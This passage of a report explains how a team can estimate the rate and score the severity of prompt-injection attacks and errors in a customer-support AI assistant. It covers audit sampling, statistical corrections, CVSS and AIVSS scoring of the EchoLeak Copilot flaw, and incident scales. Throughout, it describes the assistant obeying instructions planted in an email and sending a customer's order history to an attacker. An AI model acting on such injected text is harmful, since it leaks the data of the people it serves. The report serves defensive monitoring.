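For these 5,000 labels, it comes to 0.036 points, or 360 conversations. A purely random audit would need about 30,000 labels to do as well.

*Who Is the Regression About?*, a 2026 paper on labels that language models assign to research data, recommends that reviewers who read unflagged items concentrate on those most likely to be true cases. For the support assistant, these could be conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold or in which the assistant emailed a new address.

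*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing each unit with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its unknown label. If the team knows only whether each conversation was flagged, it should be about 27 times as likely to audit a flagged conversation as an unflagged one. The method also sets a minimum audit probability for every unit, because audits give no information about conversations that could never be selected.

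When conversations have different chances of being selected for labelling, each labelled conversation has to count for 1 divided by its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, where risk scores from the company's safety models affect which items enter the daily sample but are never used as labels. A single violation with a low chance of selection can dominate a day's estimate, so Pinterest's dashboards show an "effective sample size", which falls when a few heavily weighted items make up most of the total. The evidence that the system works comes from its own developers, who keep the rates confidential, but the sampling method is standard.

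An audit's accuracy also depends on its reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people miss more positives when positives are rare. In its field experiment, 20% of the medical images were positive. Only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations contains an attempt, so reviewers may well miss a larger share there. The support team could insert known attacks into the review queue, measure how many the reviewers catch, and exclude the inserted attacks from the estimate.

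False positives by reviewers would distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of the 4,000 unflagged conversations as attacks, they would report four attacks that never happened. Each represents 247 conversations, so the estimate would rise by almost 1,000 and roughly double. A second person should check every missed attack that the first reviewer reports.

### What an audit that finds no missed attacks means

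The detector misses 100 attempts among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 4,000 of these conversations has about a two-thirds chance of containing no missed attempts. The sample's event rate and the usual margin of error are then both zero, which wrongly suggests that the detector misses nothing.

The rule of three gives a more honest limit. If the true event rate is r, the probability of finding no events in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

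r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The reviewers found no attacks in 4,000 unflagged conversations, which puts the upper limit on the attack rate in such conversations at 0.075%, or about 740 missed attempts in the month. The detector could therefore be missing anywhere from none to almost half of all attempts.

To lower the limit to 100 missed attempts, the team would need to label about 30,000 unflagged items and find no attacks. If the detector does miss 100, a sample of that size would contain three of them on average. Finding one attack raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, and finding two raises it to 6.3 ÷ n.

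The rule needs a random sample, independent cases and reviewers who would have recognised an attack. It can't be used to limit the attack rate from a detector's count of zero flags. If a detector with unknown sensitivity flags nothing in 1,000,000 conversations, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.0003% for the flag rate but no limit for the attack rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the detector's average over all traffic and corrects it with human labels from a random sample. If a label or flag is 1 for an attempt and 0 otherwise, then

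estimate = flag rate in all traffic + average of (human label − detector's flag) in the audit sample.

Suppose the support team audits 5,000 random conversations and finds 5 attempts, while the detector flagged 54 of the same conversations. The correction is (5 − 54) ÷ 5,000, or −0.98 percentage points. Applying it to the detector's raw rate of 1.089% gives an estimate of 1.089% − 0.98% = 0.109%.

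The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the detector is, and the team doesn't have to calculate sensitivity or specificity. But the estimate can still be very noisy. If the sample had happened to contain ten more false alarms, the estimate would have been −0.09%.

A tuned version reduces this noise by giving the detector less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents it with a multiplier λ, which can be rewritten as

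estimate = event rate in the audit sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest of the traffic − flag rate in the audit sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the detector. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best value of λ. When there is far more traffic than labels, this value is close to the event rate among flagged units minus the rate among unflagged ones. For the support assistant, λ is about 0.08, so an extra flag counts as roughly a twelfth of an attempt.

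The table applies these formulas to 5,000 labels and 1,000,000 conversations. It uses the attack detector from the running example. The error column assumes that 5% of conversations contain an error and that a judge detects these conversations with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Method | 95% margin for attempts (true rate 0.1%) | 95% margin for errors (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random labels | ±0.31 points | ±0.73 points |
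| Ordinary PPI | ±0.28 points | ±0.63 points |
| Random human labels alone | ±0.088 points | ±0.60 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±0.084 points | ±0.47 points |
| Stratified audit | ±0.036 points | ±0.31 points |

The stratified audit takes 1,000 of its labels from flagged traffic in the attempts column and 2,000 in the errors column. All the margins use a normal approximation, so they are rough in the attempts column, where the samples contain few events.

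For rare attacks, the first two methods do worse than ignoring the detector, and tuned PPI is only 4% better. Most flags are false, so the flag rate is a poor indicator of how many attacks there were. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that uninformative predictions don't reduce the number of labels required. For the more common errors, tuned PPI narrows the interval by 23%.

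The last two rows are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels, tuned PPI is equivalent in large samples to averaging the event rates of flagged and unflagged units. A stratified audit does the same averaging, and its advantage comes from choosing which conversations people read.

### How the corrections performed with real judges

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. They used three datasets of 414 to 494 votes each and treated a random 10% as labelled. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. For several combinations of judge and dataset, the 90% intervals around the judge's raw results never contained the true win rate.

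| Method | Width of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI and equivalent methods | 27–30 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but mainly because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each correction used fewer than 50 labels, so a better judge would narrow the gap.

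Even a good judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Lee and colleagues examined when applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to a judge's output gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. None of the seven judges they tested met that condition on chatbot votes, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

Shen and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The method lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. With many labels, the added bias can outweigh the reduction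 in variation.

None of these tests used events as rare as attacks on the support assistant. Their results are most relevant to common errors, such as unsupported claims.

### Reusing old labels

Human labels are expensive, so a team will want to reuse January's labels to correct February's flag rate. Whether it can depends on what has stayed the same since January.

Suppose attempts double from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations in February and the detector doesn't change. The flag rate rises to 1.178%. Rogan–Gladen, using January's sensitivity and specificity, correctly gives 0.2%. The stratified formula, using January's event rates for flagged and unflagged traffic, gives 0.107%. It misses nearly the whole increase because it still uses January's 8% for the share of flags that are real, and that share has risen to 15%. Lee and colleagues likewise found in simulations that Rogan–Gladen remained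 unbiased when the true rate changed, while PPI and similar methods with old labels became biased.

If attempts stay at 0.1% but specificity falls from 99.0% to 98.9%, Rogan–Gladen with January's labels gives 0.21%, and the team would report a doubling that never happened. The stratified formula with the same labels would give 0.108%. Neither method is safe with old labels, so the team should audit each month's traffic.

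Fiedler shows that reusing calibration labels across two models can make their comparison misleading. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge and shared calibration labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33.0 points less accurate (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not describe both. The calculation divides any mismatch in these rates by J, so a small J makes the resulting error much larger.

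Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and the interval excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, shared calibration again produced a confident lead for Qwen, although this time the difference in J between the models was small enough to be chance. A support team comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore label conversations from both, even if the detector appears to perform similarly on each.

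### Comparing one month with the next

The margin for a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and the team labels 5,000 conversations each month in a stratified audit, the margins are about 360 and 440 conversations. The margin for the increase of 500 is about 570, so the team couldn't be confident that attempts had risen.

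Flag rates are much better at detecting changes, provided that the detector's accuracy stays constant. The unknown specificity cancels out when the team subtracts one month from the other:

change in prevalence = change in flag rate ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 1,000,000 conversations a month, the margin is only about 320 attempts. But a fall of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would add about 1,120 attempts to the estimate that never occurred. It makes sense to use the flag rate as an early warning and the audit to check whether the warning is real.

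Dobi and colleagues are also suspicious of sudden rises, because labelling errors inflate the measured rate of a rare event. When an alert fires at Pinterest, the team relabels the same sample and sends the items that most influence the estimate to experts. If labelling errors caused the alert, the team measures the labeller's error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes that can occur after release, including different prompts and users, updated models and adversarial use. Several of these can change the measured rate without changing the true rate.

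When the support team updates a detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for at least a week and audit a sample of those where the versions disagree. If the team has kept the traces, it can also run the new version on earlier months. Without an overlap, the chart should have a visible break where the new version starts.

A detector's false-alarm rate can change when the mix of traffic changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. If the share of hard negatives rose from 5% to 10%, the false-alarm rate would rise by about 1.3 percentage points, which is 13 times the support assistant's attack rate.

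A change in the mix of conversations can also change the true rate. Suppose 1% of the assistant's English conversations and 3% of its Mandarin ones contain an error. If the Mandarin share grows from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 1.2% to 1.6%, although the assistant is no worse in either language. The team can remove this effect by estimating each group's rate separately and combining the rates in fixed proportions. It should also publish the unadjusted rate, because customers experienced that rate.

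If attackers find wordings that halve the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, a Rogan–Gladen estimate that still uses 90% gives 0.049%, and attacks appear to have halved. The team can't detect this from old labels, so it needs to label a fresh random sample of unflagged traffic, chosen in a way that attackers can't predict. It can also run a second detector that never blocks anything, so that attackers can't learn from its decisions.

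### Clustered events

The margins above treat every unit as independent, but messages from one user often aren't. For groups of k messages with a correlation of c within each group, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × c.

If the support team labels ten messages from each of 500 users and the correlation between labels for the same user's messages is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 5,000 labels provide about as much information as 1,350 independent ones, so the correct interval is almost twice as wide as one that treats all the labels as independent.

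The simplest remedy is to sample one message from each user. Otherwise, the team can use a bootstrap, which means drawing users at random with replacement, keeping all the messages from each user drawn, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual messages instead would again treat messages from the same user as independent. Fiedler likewise recommends resampling the unit that matches the design of the evaluation.

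Campaigns have an even larger effect on predictions. If the month's 600 attempts from outside attackers had arrived independently, the margin for the underlying monthly rate would be about ±48. If whole campaigns arrive independently, the margin is about ±820, mainly because one of the 13 campaigns accounted for 400 of the attempts.

### Repeated looks at a dashboard

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when a team checks it once, at a planned time. A team that tests each day's new data against a target at the 5% significance level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the true rate stays at the target.

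Repeatedly testing results as they accumulate can also produce false differences. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results arrived. Ordinary tests wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% when the same tests were used for a single planned check.

If the team knows how many times it will look, it can divide the 5% by that number. For 30 looks, each interval needs 99.83% confidence, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide. This method is crude, but it works even when the results overlap from day to day.

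If the team hasn't fixed the number of looks in advance, it can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, a test of this type made errors in 1.6% of runs. On chatbot votes, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. That width is 100 times the support assistant's attack rate, so these figures give little indication of how many labels a team would need to monitor rare attacks.

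The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging source. A new campaign or a new version of the assistant breaks that assumption. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes an alarm for operators who check results repeatedly and also change the system. They must fix the configuration, threshold and permitted error rate before the next question arrives. Teams using simpler methods should start a new sequence after each release and record the alarm rule in advance, so that nobody can loosen the threshold after seeing an unwelcome result.

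## Scoring the severity of an event

Severity is how much harm an event did or could have done. A team has to score it separately from prevalence, because a prevalence estimate counts every event equally. For example, if a planted email makes the support assistant forward an order history to a stranger, the month's count of successful attacks rises by one whether the message arrives or bounces because the attacker has closed the address.

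People use the word "severity" for three different measurements, each with its own scales.

| What somebody scores | Question | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness | How dangerous is this flaw if somebody exploits it? | CVSS, AIVSS |
| A text | How bad is the content of this output? | Graded content scales, such as Azure AI Content Safety's |
| An event | How much harm did this do? | Incident levels, legal definitions |

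The same event can score very differently depending on whether a scale rates the weakness, the content of the output, or the harm. Suppose the assistant obeys a hidden instruction in an email and sends a customer's order history to an attacker. The weakness is serious because anyone who can send an email can exploit it. A content scale would rate the output as harmless because it is a list of ordinary household goods. The harm depends on who received the list and what it revealed.

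### CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, manages it and published version 4.0 in 2023. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some cover how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, including whether the attack works over the internet, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a victim has to do anything. The others cover the loss of confidentiality, of integrity (somebody alters data or behaviour) and of availability, both in the flawed system and in systems beyond it.

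The assessor records the answers in a short code called a vector so that others can check the reasoning. A calculator then turns the vector into a score. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

The result is the base score. IBM's *What is The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* explains that this score represents qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. Threat metrics adjust the score for how far attackers have developed an exploit, and environmental metrics adjust it for how much the affected system matters to one organisation. FIRST warns against using a CVSS score in place of a full risk assessment.

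Few qualities of a prompt injection stay constant across environments. The same planted sentence produces a wrong answer in an assistant that can only read email, and a data leak in one that can also send it. CVSS also has no metric for the chance that an exploit works. An injection that succeeds on 5% of tries could receive the same base score as one that succeeds every time, unless the assessor treats the failures as a sign of attack complexity.

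Many failures of LLM applications have no obvious place in CVSS. A reply that encourages a customer to harm himself leaks no data and breaks no server, so an assessor could reasonably answer "none" to every question about impact, which gives a score of 0. When an application invents a refund period, there is no attacker, so the questions about access and complexity are meaningless. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the add-on instructions and tools that agents can load, adds that CVSS 4.0 rates static software. CVSS 4.0 therefore doesn't account for how easily an attacker can hijack an agent's instructions, or how much more dangerous two tools become when combined, such as one that reads files and another that sends them out.

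### EchoLeak: one flaw, two scores

In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a record of a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers who found the flaw called it EchoLeak. It is the kind of Copilot leak described earlier, which a single incoming email can cause.

The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) contains two scores under CVSS 3.1, the previous version. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, or Critical. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated it 7.5, or High. They agreed on six of the eight questions, including that the attack needed no privileges or user interaction and that the loss of confidentiality was high.

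| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm extend beyond the flawed component (scope)? | Yes | No |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, changing only NVD's scope rating would raise its score to 8.6, and changing only its integrity rating would raise it to 8.2. Scope therefore affects the score more, and it is hard to judge for an LLM application. The harm crosses a boundary only if Copilot and the mailbox it reads count as separate systems. CVSS 4.0 replaces the scope question with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and for others, but the assessor still has to decide which components belong to the assistant.

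A third body, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses categories instead of a number, and it changed its own rating. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unofficial copy of the change log, shows that CISA first rated the technical impact as "partial" on 11 June. GCVE shows "total" in a decision dated 14 June. Revising a score as facts emerge is sensible, but a team that keeps only the latest score can't tell whether severity rose in a given month because events were worse or because a score was revised. The team should store each score with its date and the name of the assessor.

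The record's version field also shows how poorly a hosted assistant fits a system built for installed software. The field contains only a dash because customers never installed a numbered version. According to the security company Field Effect, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the record appeared, and customers didn't need to do anything.

### AIVSS: adding the agent to the score

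The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt by OWASP to add what CVSS leaves out for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026, and no later one seems to have replaced it. The idea is that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. An assessor works through four steps:

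1. Score the flaw with CVSS 4.0. OWASP advises against using a version 3.1 score, because its questions differ.
2. Give each of ten characteristics of the agent 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full), and add them up.
3. Calculate the uplift: (10 − base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.
4. Calculate the final score: (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place.

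The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because an attacker can reuse a demonstrated prompt injection by copying its text. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong defences that the team has validated.

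Suppose an attacker plants a line in an email that an assistant reads when a customer asks about a parcel. If the assistant is read-only, the worst result is a false answer. The assessor might rate this as an attack over the internet with low complexity, no privileges, passive participation by the customer and a low loss of integrity, which gives a base score of 5.3. In the support assistant, the same line can send an order history to the attacker, so the assessor replaces the low loss of integrity with a high loss of confidentiality, and the base score rises to 7.1.

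The factors might look like this under OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | Read-only assistant | Support assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | 0 | 1.0 | Only the support assistant acts without approval |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | It can write as well as read, within limits |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 1.0 | Text drives answers in one and actions in the other |
| Contextual awareness | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both use a few facts about the customer |
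| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 | Replies vary within limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Logs show the steps but not the reasons |
| Persistent memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | Memory lasts for one conversation |
| Dynamic identity | 0 | 0 | Each uses one fixed account |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0 | 0 | Neither works with other agents |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | Neither can change its own set-up |
| **Sum** | **2.5** | **4.5** | |

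With the default threat multiplier, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 1.14 for the read-only assistant and 2.9 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.27 for the support assistant.

| Defences | Read-only assistant | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None or weak (× 1.00) | 6.4, Medium | 8.4, High |
| Partial (× 0.83) | 5.3, Medium | 6.9, Medium |
| Strong (× 0.67) | 4.3, Medium | 5.6, Medium |

The ranking is correct, but the ten factors contribute little to it. The support assistant's factor sum is almost twice as high, but its uplift is only 0.13 points larger. Most of the two-point difference comes from CVSS, because the assessor had already accounted for the email tool when scoring confidentiality.

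The uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS base score and 10, so it is largest for flaws with low base scores. In OWASP's own examples, a slow manipulation of an assistant's goals goes from 2.1 to 7.1, while a severe misuse of tools goes from 9.4 to 9.9. For cases like the first, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring approval, instead of trying to patch the flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, which may never have a complete patch. But following the advice may lower the support team's score only slightly. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing email would reduce the autonomy factor from 1 to 0 and the final score from 8.4 to 8.1. If the assessor also counted the approval step as a strong defence, the score would drop to 5.4.

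When the assessor rates the defences as strong, the mitigation factor of 0.67 reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw in that system can be rated High or Critical. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, pending data from real deployments. Assessors also need evidence for their rating of the defences. The AI Risk Quadrant, an independent assessment of 100 agents in production, found that 83% of claimed defences had no independent verification, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*.

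The ten factors also have equal weight, so poor logging raises a score as much as the freedom to act without approval. In the same assessment, the ability to execute tools explained 76% of the variation in "blast radius", a score the assessors constructed to measure how much damage an agent could do. Some of that relationship may come from how they constructed the score, but it is still a reason to doubt that the ten factors should have equal weight.

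Scores from different versions of AIVSS aren't comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and factors adding up to 5.0 came out at 6.7, so accounting for the agent made the flaw look less severe. Version 0.8 would give about 9.4 for the same inputs, although one of the ten factors has changed. A team that switched versions without rescoring its old findings could therefore report that an unchanged flaw had jumped from Medium to Critical.

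### Scales for jailbreaks

Model developers are working on separate scales for jailbreaks that rate a technique by what it gives an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale with five levels, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily an attacker could find the technique. The total determines a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

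The baseline changes with the available tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today would score 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. So jailbreak severity scores could fall over several years merely because public tools had improved.

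The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a similar draft, which scores four dimensions from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Neither draft would help the support team much, because tricking the assistant into forwarding an order history doesn't give anyone a new ability to attack computers and so would score 0 for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still do harm, and refers such cases to ordinary security ratings and the platform's own policies.

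### How bad the content is

A graded content scale rates the wording of a text. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, gives a text a level from 0 to 7 in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which Microsoft's documentation labels safe, low, medium and high. For violence, a factual mention of an injury in a news report would usually be safe, and explicit instructions for a serious assault would be high.

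The severity level measures how harmful the text is, which is different from the probability that it is harmful. A trained classifier might score a mild insult at 0.9 because it assigns a high probability to the text being an insult, but the insult's severity should still be low. A team that treats the probability as severity will rank obvious but trivial cases above ambiguous but dangerous ones.

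The same severity level does not mean the same harm in every category. Medium is described differently for sexual content and for self-harm, and the scale does not make the two equally serious. For example, if the support assistant's reply to a customer who has just mentioned feeling hopeless scores low for self-harm, it may need attention sooner than a quotation that scores high for hate but comes from an abusive message a customer is reporting.

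Like other content-safety classifiers, the service misses harm that doesn't show in the wording. A calm statement that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe to use would score 0 in all four categories, although acting on it could kill somebody. The team therefore also needs to measure consequences.

### How much harm an event did

Incident levels are based on consequences, so a team can use them for both attacks and errors. A simple scheme for the support assistant might combine the number of people affected, whether the effects are reversible, and the cost of fixing them.

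| Level | People affected | Reversibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Staff can undo it at once, with nothing lost | Under $100 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | Staff can undo it, after a delay or extra work | $100 to $5,000 |
| 3 | 11 to 1,000 | Nobody can undo it, but the effects are limited | $5,001 to $100,000 |
| 4 | More than 1,000 | Nobody can undo it, and it threatens health, safety or livelihood | Over $100,000 |

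An event takes the highest level it reaches in any column. If the assistant wrongly cancels an order and staff reinstate it within minutes, the event is level 1. A duplicate charge of $1,840 is level 2 because of the amount. Emailing a customer's order history to a stranger is level 3 because nobody can recall the email, even though the leak affects one person and costs almost nothing. Averaging the columns would put that leak below level 2.

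Severity scores, like rates, depend on the unit the team uses. If the team scores each conversation, twenty duplicate charges of $1,840 each are twenty level 2 events. If one software fault caused them all, they are also one level 3 event, with 20 people affected and $36,800 to refund. The team should therefore link related events but keep their individual scores, as it does for campaigns.

Some of this information is available before anything goes wrong. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* assesses irreversibility from the verbs in a tool's description and the type of web request the tool makes. The support team could also label each tool in advance, marking reading an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. Labels based on verbs alone would sometimes be wrong, because staff may be able to restore a deleted order from a backup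 but not an overwritten one. Help Net Security reports that 38% of the agents in the AI Risk Quadrant assessment complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. For those agents, even a fast alert would come too late to prevent the harm, though it would help to measure it.

### Harm that could have happened

In the running example, 50 attacks succeed in a month and 5 do harm. The other 45 might have sent order histories to an address that no longer existed. An incident scale based on actual harm would rate those 45 as a nuisance at most, even though the assistant failed in the same way each time and those customers kept their privacy only by luck.

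The team should record both an actual and a potential severity level. Reviewers need a rule for setting the potential level, because almost any mistake could kill somebody if enough other circumstances were different. One workable rule is to imagine changing a single circumstance that the company didn't control, such as whether the attacker's mailbox was open. Under that rule, all 50 successful attacks have a potential level of 3, but only the 5 that caused harm can have an actual level that high. If a guardrail had also blocked 150 similar actions, the team could count these separately as prevented events with a potential level of 3.

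EchoLeak shows how much a flaw's CVSS score can differ from its rating on an incident scale, which measures actual harm. Both of its CVSS scores are in the upper part of the scale, but Field Effect reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw against real users, and CISA lists exploitation as "none". The 9.3 score isn't wrong, since it describes a weakness, but a company that added CVSS scores to its incident log would report a critical incident with no known harm.

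### The legal definition in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for reporting instead of a graded scale. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
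- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers only actual harm, so a near miss does not qualify, however bad it could have been. The harm can be caused "directly or indirectly", so the system doesn't have to be the immediate cause. If an AI system gives a hospital a wrong analysis and a doctor acts on it, harm to the patient may count.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider whose weekly audit queue is two weeks behind could therefore miss a deadline even if its reviewers eventually label every case correctly.

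High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for these systems, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the new dates. Since 2 August 2025, a separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

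An ordinary customer-support assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, so the company in the running example probably wouldn't have to report under Article 73. A leaked order history could still fall under data-protection law, which generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach. The team's log should have a separate field for each legal duty, because an event's internal severity level doesn't determine whether it is reportable.

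### Do raters agree?

A severity level is only useful for comparison if different people would assign roughly the same one. The usual check is to have two reviewers score the same events independently. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a poor measure for ordered levels because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as seriously as one between 1 and 4. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

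weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two reviewers' levels ÷ average squared difference expected by chance).

Suppose two reviewers each spread 100 events evenly over four severity levels and agree on 80 of them. Ordinary kappa is 0.73, no matter how far apart their ratings are on the other 20. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if all 20 disagreements are between levels 1 and 2, but 0.28 if they are all between levels 1 and 4. In the second case, the reviewers can't agree on which events are emergencies, and readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the 80% agreement.

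Assessors can place the same flaw in different AIVSS bands because they disagree about a single question. The support assistant scores 8.4 if the assessor treats the customer's question about the parcel as passive user interaction. Microsoft and NVD both decided that EchoLeak required no user interaction. The same choice for the support assistant would raise its CVSS score from 7.1 to 8.7 and its AIVSS score to 9.3, which is Critical. A half-point difference on one factor can also change the band. With partial defences, the assistant scores 6.9, which is Medium. OWASP's rubric doesn't clearly cover an email tool that can write to any address, so another assessor might give the assistant's tools 1.0 instead of 0.5, which would raise the AIVSS score to 7.1, or High.

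Some disagreements about severity come from the scorers' interests as well as from wording. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they report. Gleave leads an organisation that does such testing, so this is one party's account, but companies do benefit from low scores and testers from high ones. For its internal log, the support team could reduce this problem by having people who don't work on the assistant score a random sample of events before seeing anyone else's scores.

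### Language models as severity raters

A judge can score the severity of far more events than people can, but the evidence suggests that it should establish the facts and leave the final number to a formula. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested NeuroSploit, a program that uses language models to attack a practice network. When the program filled in the CVSS 3.1 metrics from the evidence it had collected and calculated the score from them, its average error compared with experts' scores was 0.12 points. When the models instead assigned a score according to the type of flaw, such as always rating a certain kind of password attack as High, the average error was 0.74 points, and four findings were two severity bands away from the experts' ratings.

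The models that scored by type did not account for whether the program had cracked the password, or what the account could do. A judge that rates every prompt injection as High would make the same mistake with the support assistant. The figures come from an evaluation of one tool against expert baselines, and the test covered conventional network flaws, in which a password is either cracked or not. Scoring how much a false reassurance had harmed a customer would probably be harder for a judge.

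For the support assistant, the judge could answer a few questions from the trace: whether the recipient was outside the company, how many customers' data the message contained, and whether the mail server accepted it. Code could then look up how reversible the tool's actions are and assign the severity level. A reviewer who disagrees with the level could see which answer was wrong. The judge should also be able to answer "unknown", because a trace rarely shows whether a customer acted on bad advice.

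Teams should measure a judge's errors separately at each severity level, because serious events are so rare that mistakes on them barely change overall accuracy. The audit sample should include extra cases that the judge or a customer identified as serious, and some that the judge rated as minor. Teams should then weight the cases as in any other stratified audit.

### Scores that look like quantities

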